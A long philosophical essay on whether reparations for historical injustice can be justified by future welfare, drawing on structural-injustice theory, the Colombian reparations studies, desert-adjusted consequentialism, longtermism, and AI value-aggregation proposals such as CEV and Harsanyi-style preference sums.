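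Alasia Nuti, another political theorist, argues that a past and a present injustice can be the same injustice in different forms. One of her examples is the poor suburbs around French cities, where many residents are migrants from North African countries that France once colonised. Another is the stereotype of Black men as criminals. White Americans developed it to defend slavery and segregation, and it still makes police violence more likely. Nuti thinks the living have duties of justice to address injustices that persist in this way, but not those that have really ended. Otherwise, she argues, France would have no principled reason to be more concerned about its Caribbean colonies than about Louis IX's crusade against Tunis in 1270.

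### What history adds for an egalitarian

None of this yet shows that an egalitarian needs to give weight to past injustice. If police are shooting unarmed Black men, that is unjust however it started, and history may matter only as evidence about causes and remedies. Blomfield calls this challenge the redundancy thesis, the view that a forward-looking principle of equality, together with the facts, accounts for every duty of justice people now have.

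She thinks egalitarians can reject the thesis, because history can make a moral difference in three ways. It can make an otherwise harmless inequality unjust, for instance if one group owns more paintings than another because it stole them. It can make an inequality more urgent to remedy. It can also affect who should provide the remedy and what they should say. If the present inequality between Britain and Jamaica were just bad luck, a general fund for poorer countries might be enough. But if it results from slavery, Britain may have to pay Jamaica directly and explain why.

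Britain's compensation for the end of slavery shows how much it can matter whom a government pays. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Britain borrowed to fund the compensation, and its taxpayers finished paying off the loan in 2015.

Blomfield makes a good case that egalitarians can consistently support reparations. But her argument counts the past wrong as a reason, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to justify reparations by the future alone. Such a person could also dispute her claim about urgency, since Robert's need seemed no greater than that of his neighbour, whom a flood had left just as badly off.

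### The complaint that the wrong goes missing

Critics of structural theories think these theories have lost sight of the victims. Nuti says that Tony Blair's 1997 apology for the Irish famine of the 1840s may have done some good, but that he had no duty of justice to make it if the injustice had not persisted until then. Stark disagrees. She imagines a society that once lived entirely by fishing, until one generation carelessly overfished and caused a famine. Later generations found other ways to live, and now everyone's basic needs are met, but nobody ever acknowledged the wrong, and some families still tell painful stories about it. She thinks the living should do something to repair it.

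Nuti could answer that the pain and fear are present harms. If so, Stark's example is not a clear case of an injustice that has ended. Butt uses a real case to separate the two kinds of reason. In 1952, Britain convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of "gross indecency" for a homosexual relationship and made him choose between prison and hormone injections. He died two years later, apparently by suicide. The government apologised in 2009, the Queen pardoned him in 2013, and a later law pardoned 65,000 other men, about 15,000 of whom were still alive.

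Since gay people still face discrimination, Nuti can easily support these pardons. Butt, however, thinks that officials who pardoned Turing only for the sake of people living now would be using him as a means, and might even be wronging him again. He quotes the philosopher Charles Mills, who imagined governments giving money to the descendants of enslaved or colonised people purely out of concern for equality. Mills thought this would still fail to address "the actual wrong involved".

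McKeown, in *No Apologies*, finds that writing about structural and historical injustice rarely discusses apology, and considers this a mistake. The usual idea of a political apology may not suit injustices with many participants, but she argues that newer, "transformative" conceptions do. If she is right, structural theorists can correct the omission without giving up their approach. Page (2022), in *Reparations for White Supremacy*, defends the structural approach in the case of Black Americans because it draws attention to a long series of state-sponsored injustices instead of treating slavery as a separate episode.

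Nuti worries that repairing finished wrongs would take money and attention from people who need help now. Butt replies that it need not. A university with links to slavery may have duties because of its own history, and meeting them doesn't shrink the state's budget. Some people may also give more if they think they are honouring the dead. But he grants that a government agency with a fixed budget might sensibly spend all of it on injustices that persist. The choice between the health programme and the payment involves that kind of budget.

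### What payments did for victims in Colombia

Forward-looking arguments for reparations need evidence that reparations work. The best evidence comes from Colombia, where decades of war between guerrillas, paramilitary groups and state forces left 8.9 million registered victims between 1985 and 2019. In 2011 the government committed to compensating more than seven million people, and it has since paid more than a million. Guarin, Londoño-Vélez and Posso (2023) studied the effects of these payments in *Reparations as Development*.

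Each recipient got a single payment of between $4,300 and $10,200, depending on the abuse they had suffered. The average was more than three times a household's yearly income, since most victims are poor. The payment came with a personal letter from the state expressing remorse. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, though officials encouraged them to invest it in education, a business or a home.

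Guarin and colleagues used the timing of the payments to estimate their effects, following people before and after they received the money. This was possible because the state paid less than 1% of eligible victims each year, and victims could not predict when their turn would come. Simply comparing paid and unpaid victims could mislead, because the two groups might differ in other ways. The researchers linked the national register of victims to ten sets of government records, on matters such as jobs, health care and exam results.

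| Outcome | Estimated effect of payment |
|---|---|
| Formal wage employment | 1.7% lower (0.2 percentage points) |
| Emergency department visits after one year | 5.38% less likely |
| Emergency department visits after four years | 17.15% less frequent |
| Children's high school exit-test scores | 7% of a standard deviation higher |
| High school graduation | No effect |
| First-time undergraduate enrolment | 24% higher |

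Recipients also started more businesses, kept them open longer, and bought more homes and land. The small fall in employment came from young people leaving risky, badly paid jobs. Almost everyone in Colombia has health cover, so the fall in emergency visits probably reflects better health. The gain in test scores is modest and would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, but the rise in university enrolment is large. Guarin and colleagues find that the benefits can exceed the cost even under cautious assumptions.

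This is strong evidence that large payments to poor victims can reduce disadvantage for years, but it does not show that the payments worked because they were reparations. The money and the letter came together, so the results cannot separate the effect of an apology from that of the cash. The team also did not compare victims with equally poor people who received the same sum for some other reason. An adviser concerned only with future welfare could conclude from the study that governments should give poor people large lump sums, whether or not anyone has wronged them.

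### Do reparations build trust?

The evidence is much weaker on trust, which matters more to Wenar's argument. *Conflict, Social Protection, and Reparations* (Guarin and Londoño-Vélez, 2025) reviews studies from several countries. In a 2015 Colombian survey, more than half of the victims who had received compensation said it helped them feel recognised, but two-thirds said the money alone gave them no sense of justice. Victims in Algeria and Morocco rejected early rounds of compensation because the payments came without a public apology or an admission of responsibility. In Argentina, the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children had disappeared under military rule, refused compensation because they feared it was meant to buy their silence.

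Guarin and Londoño-Vélez find little sign that reparations reduce victims' distrust of the state, and in Peru and Sierra Leone badly run programmes increased resentment. Pamina Firchow compared two rural communities in Colombia, only one of which had received reparations, and found little reconciliation in either. Two communities are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the surveys rely on victims' self-reports. Still, Wenar thinks reparations should be judged by whether they work, and there is not yet good evidence that payments work in the way he hopes.

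Facing the wrong openly may do more for relations, but it can also harm people's mental health. In a randomised trial covering 2,383 people in 200 villages in Sierra Leone, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) studied community forums held after the civil war, in which victims described atrocities and perpetrators confessed. People in villages with forums were more forgiving towards perpetrators, had larger social networks and contributed more to public goods. They also suffered more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In the villages that the team followed for longest, both the social benefits and the psychological harms were still present after 31 months.

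The forums offered no compensation, so the trial provides no direct evidence about payments. It does show that a program can increase trust while harming individual well-being, so an adviser's recommendation would depend on whether they counted only trust or only mental health. Guarin and Londoño-Vélez suggest that sustained counselling may be a better way to help victims heal.

### From victims to their descendants

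All of this research concerns people who lived through the wrong or lost close relatives to it. The results could be different for descendants of people whom a state wronged in 1850. A hearing might distress them less because they have no memories of the event to revive, but they also have no living perpetrators to forgive.

The effects of money probably depend more on how poor the recipients are than on who suffered the wrong. Guarin and colleagues contrast their results with studies of large lottery wins in the United States and Sweden, which found no effect on physical health or school performance, and little or none on college attendance. They think the Colombian payments did more because the recipients were poor and could not easily borrow to invest. If so, a payment might help Mara a lot and Owen, the wealthy surgeon, very little.

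*Reparations and Persistent Racial Wealth Gaps* (Boerma and Karabarbounis, 2022) models the effects of reparations for Black Americans over several generations. In the model, families learn from experience how well risky investments pay. After more than a century of exclusion from labour and capital markets, Black families expect low returns, so fewer of them start businesses. A transfer large enough to equalise average wealth today does not close the gap permanently, because Black families continue to invest more cautiously. Subsidies for Black entrepreneurs do more to close the gap in the long run.

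The result depends on how slowly families change their expectations. The Colombian payments did lead people to start businesses, but the state had urged them to do so. Nobody has yet followed the recipients for a generation. If the model is right, an adviser who considers only future welfare and wants to close the wealth gap should recommend subsidies instead of cheques. Someone who thinks the money is a debt would find this presumptuous, because creditors do not normally have to show that they will invest what they are owed.

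## Does judging by outcomes mean ignoring the past?

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no alternative would have a better outcome. This does not imply that only welfare makes an outcome good, or that only the future counts. A consequentialist therefore need not treat the seizure of 1850 only as evidence about what will happen next, and someone who regards reparations as a debt may not have to reject consequentialism.

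The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry explains that consequentialists often compare whole possible worlds. A possible world includes everything that ever happens in it, so the soldiers of 1850 are part of every outcome the state could now choose. Consequentialism alone doesn't specify what makes one world better than another, so a consequentialist could think a world where states make amends for broken treaties is better than one where they don't but welfare is slightly higher.

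This consequentialist rejects welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends only on how well lives go. Welfarists can also take the past into account, because past people's lives went well or badly, and on some ways of adding up welfare those lives affect what is best now. Someone who looks only forward need not be a welfarist. They might, for instance, want future societies to be equal even where equality makes nobody's life go better.

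The future-only adviser accepts all three ideas, as most utilitarians do. *Utility and Just Deserts* (2005) defends a more modest form of utilitarianism, as a theory of how to show people equal concern when none of them has a special claim. On this view, comparing 120 units with 100 would settle what to do with the fund only if Mara's people had no valid claim to it. But the view doesn't explain how much welfare a valid claim is worth.

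### When past lives cancel out

A ranking of outcomes is separable if lives that a choice does not affect make no difference to it. The simplest separable ranking adds up everyone's welfare. Suppose all the people who have ever died had *P* units of welfare in total. The health programme then leads to a world worth *P* + 120, and the payment leads to one worth *P* + 100. The health programme is better by 20 whatever *P* is. If a historian discovered that the families of 1850 had suffered twice as much as anyone thought, both totals would fall by the same amount.

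On the view that a higher average welfare across all lives, past ones included, is always better, a couple would need to know how well people lived in the past to tell whether having a child would improve the world. Suppose 100 people have lived so far, each at a welfare level of 2, and the couple's child would live at level 5. The child would raise the average from 2 to about 2.03. If the 100 people had lived at level 10, the same child would lower the average to about 9.95.

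Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981. Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984 with the example of the ancient Egyptians, pointing out that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. The objection applies only when the options lead to different numbers of people. If the health programme and the payment would leave the population the same size, dividing both totals by that number does not change which is larger.

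Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to defend averaging. He groups people by when they were born, for example by year, and calculates the value of a population by adding up the average lifetime welfare of each group. No present choice affects the groups the Egyptians belong to, so their averages cancel out when we compare options. Grill admits that the value of a person's life still depends on how well their contemporaries fare, and he finds it implausible that his own life should have less value the happier his brother is. He is less troubled by such results for people who do not exist yet.

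In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) reply that being born at about the same time is not enough to make one life relevant to another. On Grill's view, whether an ancient Mesoamerican woman should have a child would depend on the welfare of Egyptians, even though neither could reach the other. If animals count too, modern parents might have reason to avoid having a happy child in a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch, because the child would raise the average more in a smaller group.

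Their most damaging example involves three people. Two, with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31, are born in one period, and a third, with 11, is born in the next. The average welfare for the two periods is 26 and 11, which adds up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses one unit of welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Grill's view counts this as a large improvement, even though the same three people exist and each is worse off. Simply adding up or averaging all three people's welfare would not give this result.

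Some separable views may not avoid Egyptology entirely either. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up the results, so a new life improves the world only if it is good enough. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a scientist who could create a duplicate of Tutankhamun from his DNA and information about his memories. Whether to subtract the fixed amount again depends on whether the duplicate's life is a new one or a continuation of Tutankhamun's, so the scientist might have to find out what Tutankhamun was like. On the total view, which subtracts nothing, it makes no difference whether the life is new.

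None of these views would help Mara's people, because they give weight to past welfare but not to past wrongs. If a flood rather than soldiers had ruined the families in 1850, the average would have fallen by the same amount. A lower past average also makes it easier for any new life to count as an improvement, whether the child belongs to Mara's people or to the family of the officer who gave the order.

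The Egyptology objection does little to discredit their claim, however. Tarsney and colleagues allow that it can be reasonable to care about inequality between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community, even when a choice affects only some of them. A state and a people whose treaty it broke seem to have at least as close a relationship. Someone can therefore object to the relevance of ancient Egyptians and still think that the treaty of 1842 matters.

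### Giving deserved benefits more weight

A view that judges by outcomes can still count past wrongs if it values a benefit partly by whether the recipient deserves it. Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, imagines a world of Haves and Have Nots. The Haves live pleasantly on goods they stole, and are cruel to the people they stole from. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives but treat everyone with respect. Some new goods would produce the same total pleasure whichever group received them. A utilitarian therefore has no reason to favor the Have Nots, but almost anyone else would favor them.

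Feldman's solution is to adjust the value of each pleasure or pain according to how much the person deserves it. Feldman argues in *Desert* (1997) that people can then still believe they should always make the world as good as they can. Arrhenius's *Desert as Fit* lists past hardship, moral worth, effort, and "rights and legitimate claims" among the factors that determine what someone deserves on Feldman's theory. A broken treaty could therefore affect how good it would be to pay Mara.

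Adjusting the value of welfare for what people deserve is hard to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry first tries multiplying the welfare people get by the welfare they deserve. Suppose Smith deserves 10 units and Jones deserves 20, but only one of them can have 10 units. Giving them to Smith is worth 100, and giving them to Jones is worth 200. But if Jones already has 100 units and Smith has none, then by this method giving the next 10 to Jones is still worth more, even though he already has five times what he deserves.

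A better formula measures how closely people's welfare fits what they deserve. If *w* is a person's welfare (here, not the weight of a claim) and *d* is what they deserve, their contribution to the value of the world is:

*w* − |*w* − *d*|

Giving the 10 units to Smith now raises the value of the world by 20, while giving them to Jones adds nothing. In general, each unit a person receives counts double until they have what they deserve, and any further units add no value.

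Under this formula, the fund's payment of 100 units to Mara's people is worth 200 if they would still have less than they deserve afterwards. The health programme's 120 units are worth 240 if the same is true of its patients, but nothing if they already have as much as they deserve. In that case, even curing a contented person of a painful disease would do no good. The formula also gives some equal and unequal distributions the same score. If Mara and her cousin each deserve 50 units and there are 60 to share, giving them 30 each scores 20, and so does giving one of them 50 and the other 10.

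Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) avoids the first problem by treating desert as only one perspective for valuing an outcome. From this perspective, the best result is for people to get exactly what they deserve. If someone deserves a good life, giving them too much is less bad than giving them too little by the same amount. Kagan also compares people with one another, so if one person has more than they deserve, it can be better if others do too. Ingmar Persson, in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (1997), criticises Feldman for leaving out such comparisons.

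Desert is also an awkward basis for a claim to land. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desert distinguishes it from entitlement, which depends on social or legal rules. If a grandfather leaves his fortune to a rich, vicious grandchild, that grandchild is entitled to it, even if a poor, kind one deserves it more. Similarly, if the state broke a treaty with a people, it owes something even to its selfish or lazy members. The philosopher W. D. Ross, whom Feldman and Skow (2020) quote in *Notes to Desert*, also separated repairing injuries from distributing happiness according to merit.

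An adviser could therefore adjust for entitlement instead. Rendall proposes that a benefit is more valuable the stronger the recipient's claim to it. He focuses mainly on the claims of people who are worse off, but a claim based on a treaty could work the same way. If the adviser multiplied the payment's 100 units by 1.3, the payment would score 130, higher than the health programme. Any multiplier above 1.2 would be enough.

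Two difficulties remain. The multiplier adds weight to a claim only after someone has shown that the claim is valid, which requires the arguments about debts and descendants that the adjustment was supposed to build on. The multiplier also makes no difference when repair brings no welfare. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a neighbour accidentally tears up your plants and owes you an apology, but you do not care about the garden or the neighbour. The apology would add no welfare, so multiplying its value by 1.3 would still give zero. One could answer that only moral desert affects the value of the world and that this apology is too trivial to count, but that answer is less convincing when a state owes an apology for hanging a people's leaders on false charges.

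### An unrepaired wrong as a bad in itself

Repair can count even when it adds no welfare, if an unrepaired wrong in itself makes an outcome worse. Arrhenius's version of Feldman's theory similarly treats the fit between what people get and what they deserve as a separate source of value, added to the value of their pleasure. Feldman gives a value of −49 to the life of someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets only one. Arrhenius can divide this into 1 for the pleasure and −50 for the mismatch, so we can be glad about the pleasure while regretting the injustice.

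The payment could likewise score 100 for the welfare it produces and another 30 for repairing the wrong. The weighing adviser reaches 130 this way, so it can be a consequentialist. The seizure itself happened in every outcome, so it cancels out, like the welfare of the dead. But the state can still affect whether the seizure is repaired. Wrongs that nobody can now repair also cancel out, so the adviser need not consider every massacre in history before choosing between two uses of a fund.

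A welfarist will ask how an outcome can be worse if it is worse for nobody. Suppose two worlds have the same people, each equally happy in both, and differ only in whether a state once apologised for a seizure that everyone has forgotten. Some people will see no reason to prefer either world, while others will think the apology makes one slightly better, just as it seems better if the man in Butt's example, whom the state framed for murder, is no longer remembered as a killer. I doubt either side could persuade the other with such a case.

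A more practical difficulty is that an unrepaired wrong, counted as a bad feature of the world, is equally bad whoever committed it. Suppose the money that would repair the state's own wrong could instead repair two equally serious wrongs by a neighbouring state. If the government aims to leave as few wrongs unrepaired as possible, it should pay the neighbour's victims first. Mara's people could reasonably object that debts don't work this way. Someone who steals Alice's computer still owes her for it after replacing two that other people stole.

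A consequentialist can respond by letting each state rank outcomes differently, giving more weight to its own unrepaired wrongs. This preserves the state's obligation to repair them, but it leaves no single ranking an AI can use when someone asks what is best for humanity, so the AI would have to ask who will act on its answer.

### Can the dead gain or lose?

A welfarist might reach a similar conclusion by counting the interests of the dead. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that slander can harm people who never find out about it, because they have an interest in their good name as well as in avoiding hurt feelings. Thomas Nagel thought it could be a misfortune for a man if his executor ignored his wishes. If things can be bad for people without affecting their experience, people may still be harmed after they die.

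The obvious objection is that the victims are no longer alive to benefit. A woman who lost her farm in 1850 and died in 1880 will not feel any better if the state pays her descendants tomorrow. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain can be good or bad for people, would conclude that the payment does nothing for her. Defenders of posthumous interests reply that it could benefit her without changing the past. If she spent thirty years petitioning for the land, the payment would make it true that her efforts were not in vain, much as a later famine can make it true that a farmer's warnings were right.

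In the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2022), Benjamin Kultgen objects that if the dead can be harmed, small harms could add up without limit. He imagines Rosa, who dies contented at 100 after an excellent life, with a mild wish that people will say only good things about her after her death. Her neighbours decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult whose members speak ill of her every day. If each insult harms her a little, then after thousands of years her life will turn out not to have been worth living. Kultgen thinks this is absurd and concludes that nobody can be harmed after death.

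The example is a serious problem for anyone who adds up posthumous harms like units of welfare, but less so for someone who thinks there is a limit to how much the frustration of one mild wish can matter. Kultgen rejects such limits, and mentions an argument by Ben Bramble that doesn't depend on adding up small harms. Van Gogh has had enormous success since his death. If this benefited him, his life may not have been so unfortunate after all, which seems wrong.

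Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, tries to avoid the question of whether the dead can benefit. She argues that justice should concern people's opportunities to have their preferences fulfilled, and that many of these opportunities continue after death. If a thief steals a novelist's manuscript from her publisher, returning it removes an obstacle to her becoming a published author, whether or not she is still alive. Stemplowska thinks that returning it after the novelist's death can lessen the injustice. She observes that Michael Ridge's *Giving the Dead Their Due* (2003) assumes that people have duties to the dead without trying to justify them.

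Stemplowska's account applies to a murdered activist who had planned to give money to a forest fund. Nobody can restore the activist's chance to donate, but others can bring about part of what she wanted. Stemplowska argues that the living do not need the activist's consent, because consent matters partly as a way of respecting people's ability to change their minds, and the dead no longer have that ability.

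Counting the wishes of the dead does not automatically favour victims. The settlers who moved onto the land in 1850 probably wanted their descendants to keep it. If the settlers outnumbered the people who lost their homes, a simple count would support leaving things as they are. Stemplowska avoids this by excluding preferences, such as a racist's wish for a racist statue, that conflict with other requirements of justice. But the adviser then has to know which side committed the injustice before counting anyone's wishes, so the wrong has to matter independently of those wishes.

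Her account may also support something less than a cash payment. She allows that justice might have to ignore people's preferences about other people's welfare, since otherwise those with many well-wishers could end up with more than their share. That would exclude the dead families' hopes for their descendants' prosperity, but not their wishes to be remembered or to have others complete their projects. A memorial or a restored burial ground might fulfil those wishes.

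### A debt against 100 trillion lives

All these methods add something to the payment's score, but the stakes for a very large future could outweigh it. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is at least one of the most important moral priorities. The philosopher Jordan Walters argues in *Longtermism and its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that longtermists seem unable to account for the moral importance of the past. An American funeral costs between $7,000 and $12,000 on average, and about 3.4 million people die in the United States each year. A strict longtermist could ask why anyone should spend this money on the dead when it might help prevent human extinction.

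Walters imagines an "indifference pill" that would remove all grief and attachment to the past, leaving people free to care about future generations. He expects most people to refuse it, even once they know the downsides of their attachment. He admits this is only an appeal to intuition. Refusing the pill also doesn't show how much money the dead should get.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate that the expected number of future people is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, if humanity stays on Earth. Allowing for space settlement or digital minds raises the estimate to between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such figures with great caution.

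Suppose the government could instead spend the fund on research that would reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in a billion, and that each future life would contain 50 units of welfare.

| Expected future people | Expected extra lives | Expected gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 100 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100,000 | 5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 50 billion |

A weight of 30 is enough to beat the health programme, but it is negligible here. Even if the claim were worth a million units, the payment would lose to the research in the second row, and by far more in the third. The health programme's 120 units are also negligible beside the research, so the problem affects the living as well as claims about the past. Increasing the weight doesn't solve it, because a large enough estimate of future welfare would exceed any finite weight.

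The first row uses a less optimistic assumption, a 0.1% risk of extinction every year. Humanity would then last about another 1,000 years on average. With 100 million births a year, that would mean about 10¹¹ future people, and a claim worth a million units would easily win. Schmidt and Barrett note that longtermists who look furthest ahead may have to assume that the risk of extinction will become very low if humanity survives the next century or so. It would be strange if the state's duty to Mara's people depended on whether the risk will fall that low. The Egyptology objection similarly held that a decision about having children shouldn't depend on facts about the distant past.

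Anyone who tries to avoid this by rejecting longtermism, no matter how many future people could benefit, also faces difficulties. Wilkinson (2023) develops a series of impossibility results for this view in *How to neglect the long term*. An adviser that weighs debts for past injustice against future welfare may therefore have to accept that those debts will rarely decide what it recommends when the future at stake is large enough.

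The adviser could give the claim infinite weight, or give justice absolute priority over welfare. *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities* argues that Feldman's theory already gives justice this priority, and so amounts to a theory of duties that limit the pursuit of good outcomes. Whether or not this is right about Feldman, the obvious problem with absolute priority is that an unpaid debt of $10 would outweigh the lives of a million people.

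The constraint adviser leaves the debt out of the calculation. Suppose a charity's treasurer finds $5,000 in its account that belongs to someone else. She should return it, even if the charity could do more good with it. Schmidt and Barrett point out that the standard case for longtermism requires only a strong duty to do good, which other duties can limit. A state could accept that duty and still think it applies only to money the state doesn't owe to anyone.

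This protects the debt however many people may live in the future, but the constraint adviser makes an exception for emergencies. If an emergency is any case where more than a certain amount of welfare would be lost, a large enough future population could again outweigh the debt. With the limit at 200 units, the research would count as an emergency in every row of the table, and the state would never have to pay while such research needed money.

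The adviser could limit the exception to disasters that are likely to happen without the money, such as an epidemic that has already begun. The state would then pay Mara's people before spending anything on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. This seems reasonable for a single payment, but if a thousand governments each accepted a separate one-in-a-million risk of extinction to pay what they owed, the combined risk would be about one in a thousand.

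## What do proposals for combining human values do with the past?

Designers who do not want to choose between the future-only adviser and its rivals might let humanity choose through value aggregation, which is any procedure that turns many people's values or interests into one ranking or decision. They would still have to decide whose values to include and what position each person starts from, and past wrongs have affected both.

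### Whose wishes does CEV start from?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for an AI far more capable than people. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky wants the AI to treat humanity as a good helper would treat Fred, by working out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would then act where those wishes agree. He calls this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

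Agreement here depends on how strongly and clearly people hold a wish, as well as how many hold it, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular outcome.

CEV starts from the wishes of a set of people called the extrapolation base, which Yudkowsky limits to people now alive. A later reference page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, explains why the base leaves out the dead, though some arguments against including other groups do not apply to them. Animals or extraterrestrials might have very strange wishes, but dead humans probably wanted much the same things as living ones. Some of the dead also contributed to the project, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent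 machines in the 1960s.

The page relies on two other reasons for starting with only living people. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people with different interests could agree on, and it covers everyone who can now take part in politics. The dead could also be added later. If most living people would, on reflection, think it fair to count the wishes of the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, the AI could add him. If they would not, he would remain left out and could not object.

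This makes sense as a way to stop people fighting over the AI, but it is a poor reason for ignoring a creditor, since a debt does not lapse when the person owed it can no longer make trouble. Young children and uncontacted tribes cannot object either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. The families of 1850 will not live in that future, so any claim they have rests on what the state did to them.

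A commenter on the same page doubts that the living are an obvious choice. Someone else could propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to each person's present influence, and the commenter thinks none of these options stands out enough to settle the argument. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also leaves open whose values to include, and mentions the dead among the groups to be decided on.

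Including the dead might not help Mara's people, because it would add the settlers who took the land and the voters who approved, as well as the families who lost it. Yudkowsky asks "should the past have a veto over the future?" when he considers whether programmers should inspect CEV's results before the AI acts on them. He points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

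The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because CEV would improve the wishes of the dead too. A settler's vote would reflect what he would have wanted after learning how the soldiers cleared the land. But the AI would have to model his mind from whatever he left behind, because it could not examine his brain. A colonel whose letters fill an archive would be easier to model than a farmer who never learned to write, so the best-represented victims would tend to be those who had the most power.

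Counting only the values of living people creates its own bias. Suppose hunger after the seizure killed many of the families, so Mara's people number 10,000 today instead of 20,000. If each person has an equal say, the deaths have halved the group's influence on what the AI does. If the whole group had died, only outsiders could ask for repair.

### What might the living want on reflection?

CEV could still recommend repair if living people would want it once they knew more. Citizens who were taught at school that the families "ceded" their land would find out about the burning houses. Yudkowsky also wants CEV to allow for moral growth. He notes that even people who are not very old can remember when Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expects that some practice that seems normal now will later look like a crime. Refusing to honour an old treaty could be such a practice.

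Citizens who had heard every argument might instead side with Wenar and conclude that the claim has no force of its own. Or they might stay divided, in which case the AI should leave the matter alone. Whoever holds the land now would then keep it, just as they would if the claim were rejected.

Yudkowsky expects some old conflicts to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but their hatreds oppose each other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. He says the AI's starting rules would not mention whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine, a region they fought over for generations. It is good for hatreds to cancel, but if one people wants its valley back and another wants to keep it, those wishes also cancel, even if only one people has a good claim.

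A small group might still get its way on an issue that others hardly care about. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who could use much of their share of influence to protect animals if most people had only a slight preference the other way. Mara's people could do the same for the burial grounds, but they would then have less influence over everything else. Arbital defends this arrangement for animals by arguing that not everyone agrees that justice requires protecting them, and that programmers have no special reason to side with those who do. A programmer could say the same about the land. Mara could answer that her people should not have to give up influence to get back what is already theirs.

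Another of Arbital's suggestions would let past wrongs affect the outcome less visibly. As a safeguard against a cruel majority, the people who contributed to building the AI might get a single yes-or-no vote on the result, weighted by contribution. If money counts as a contribution, a family whose fortune began with land from the 1850 seizure could have more say in that vote than all of Mara's people.

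### Adding up preferences

A simpler approach is to add up what people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers often justify this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI, chooses between risky options consistently enough for a utility function to represent their preferences. This is a function that gives each outcome a number, so that they always prefer the option with the highest expected number. Suppose also that everyone agrees about the probabilities, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever every person does. The AI's utility for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the utilities of the *n* people:

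*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who had an equal chance of being anyone and was not averse to risk would want the highest average welfare.

The formula doesn't limit what people may care about, so a wish for repair counts if living people have it. Suppose 60 citizens each want the state to honour its treaty, and each wish is worth half a unit. This adds 30 units to the payment's 100, so the payment beats the health programme by 130 to 120. A generation later, only 20 citizens care. Their wishes add 10 units, and the health programme wins by 120 to 110, although nothing about the seizure has changed.

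The weighing adviser also added 30 units, but those measured the strength of the claim. Here the 30 units measure how many people care and how much. A government could therefore reduce what it owes by removing the seizure from school textbooks. Critics found a similar moral hazard in Waldron's thesis.

Using the preferences people would have if they were better informed would remove this incentive, but it might not correct for resignation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. If Mara's grandparents gave up hope of returning to the valley, they may have taught their children to want other things. Those children might know every detail of the seizure and still not want the land. Some, perhaps including Waldron, would call this recovery, and others would call it a further effect of the wrong, but in either case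 the sum would include no preference from them for getting the land back.

Giving Mara's people larger fixed weights, say 1.5 each instead of 1, is the wrong way to represent a debt to them, because a debt concerns one matter and ends with payment. Harsanyi's weights are the same for every outcome, so the extra half would apply to decisions about bus routes and hospital hours as well as land, and it would remain after the state had paid in full.

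Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, discuss sums of this kind as possible goals for AI, along with functions that rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. They acknowledge that such functions may leave out duties and other considerations besides consequences. A designer could add a separate term for a broken duty, but they think deciding its size would be difficult. This is the same problem as choosing a value for the weighing adviser's *w*.

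Their more practical proposal is that an AI should follow only the rankings a society generally agrees on, such as that it is good to save lives, and leave other questions open until politics settles them. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups usually agree on less. Mara's people might agree unanimously that the state should pay while the country as a whole is split, in which case only an AI serving Mara's people would have an instruction. This proposal avoids inventing a consensus, but it doesn't help the government decide what to do about the fund.

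### Should wishes about other people count?

Suppose 48 of the 60 citizens who want the treaty honoured do not belong to Mara's people and would gain nothing from the payment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including morality, and think Harsanyi's theorem applies most intuitively to the first kind. If the AI counts only preferences about one's own welfare, it leaves out the 24 units from those 48 citizens. The payment then scores at most 106, and the health programme wins.

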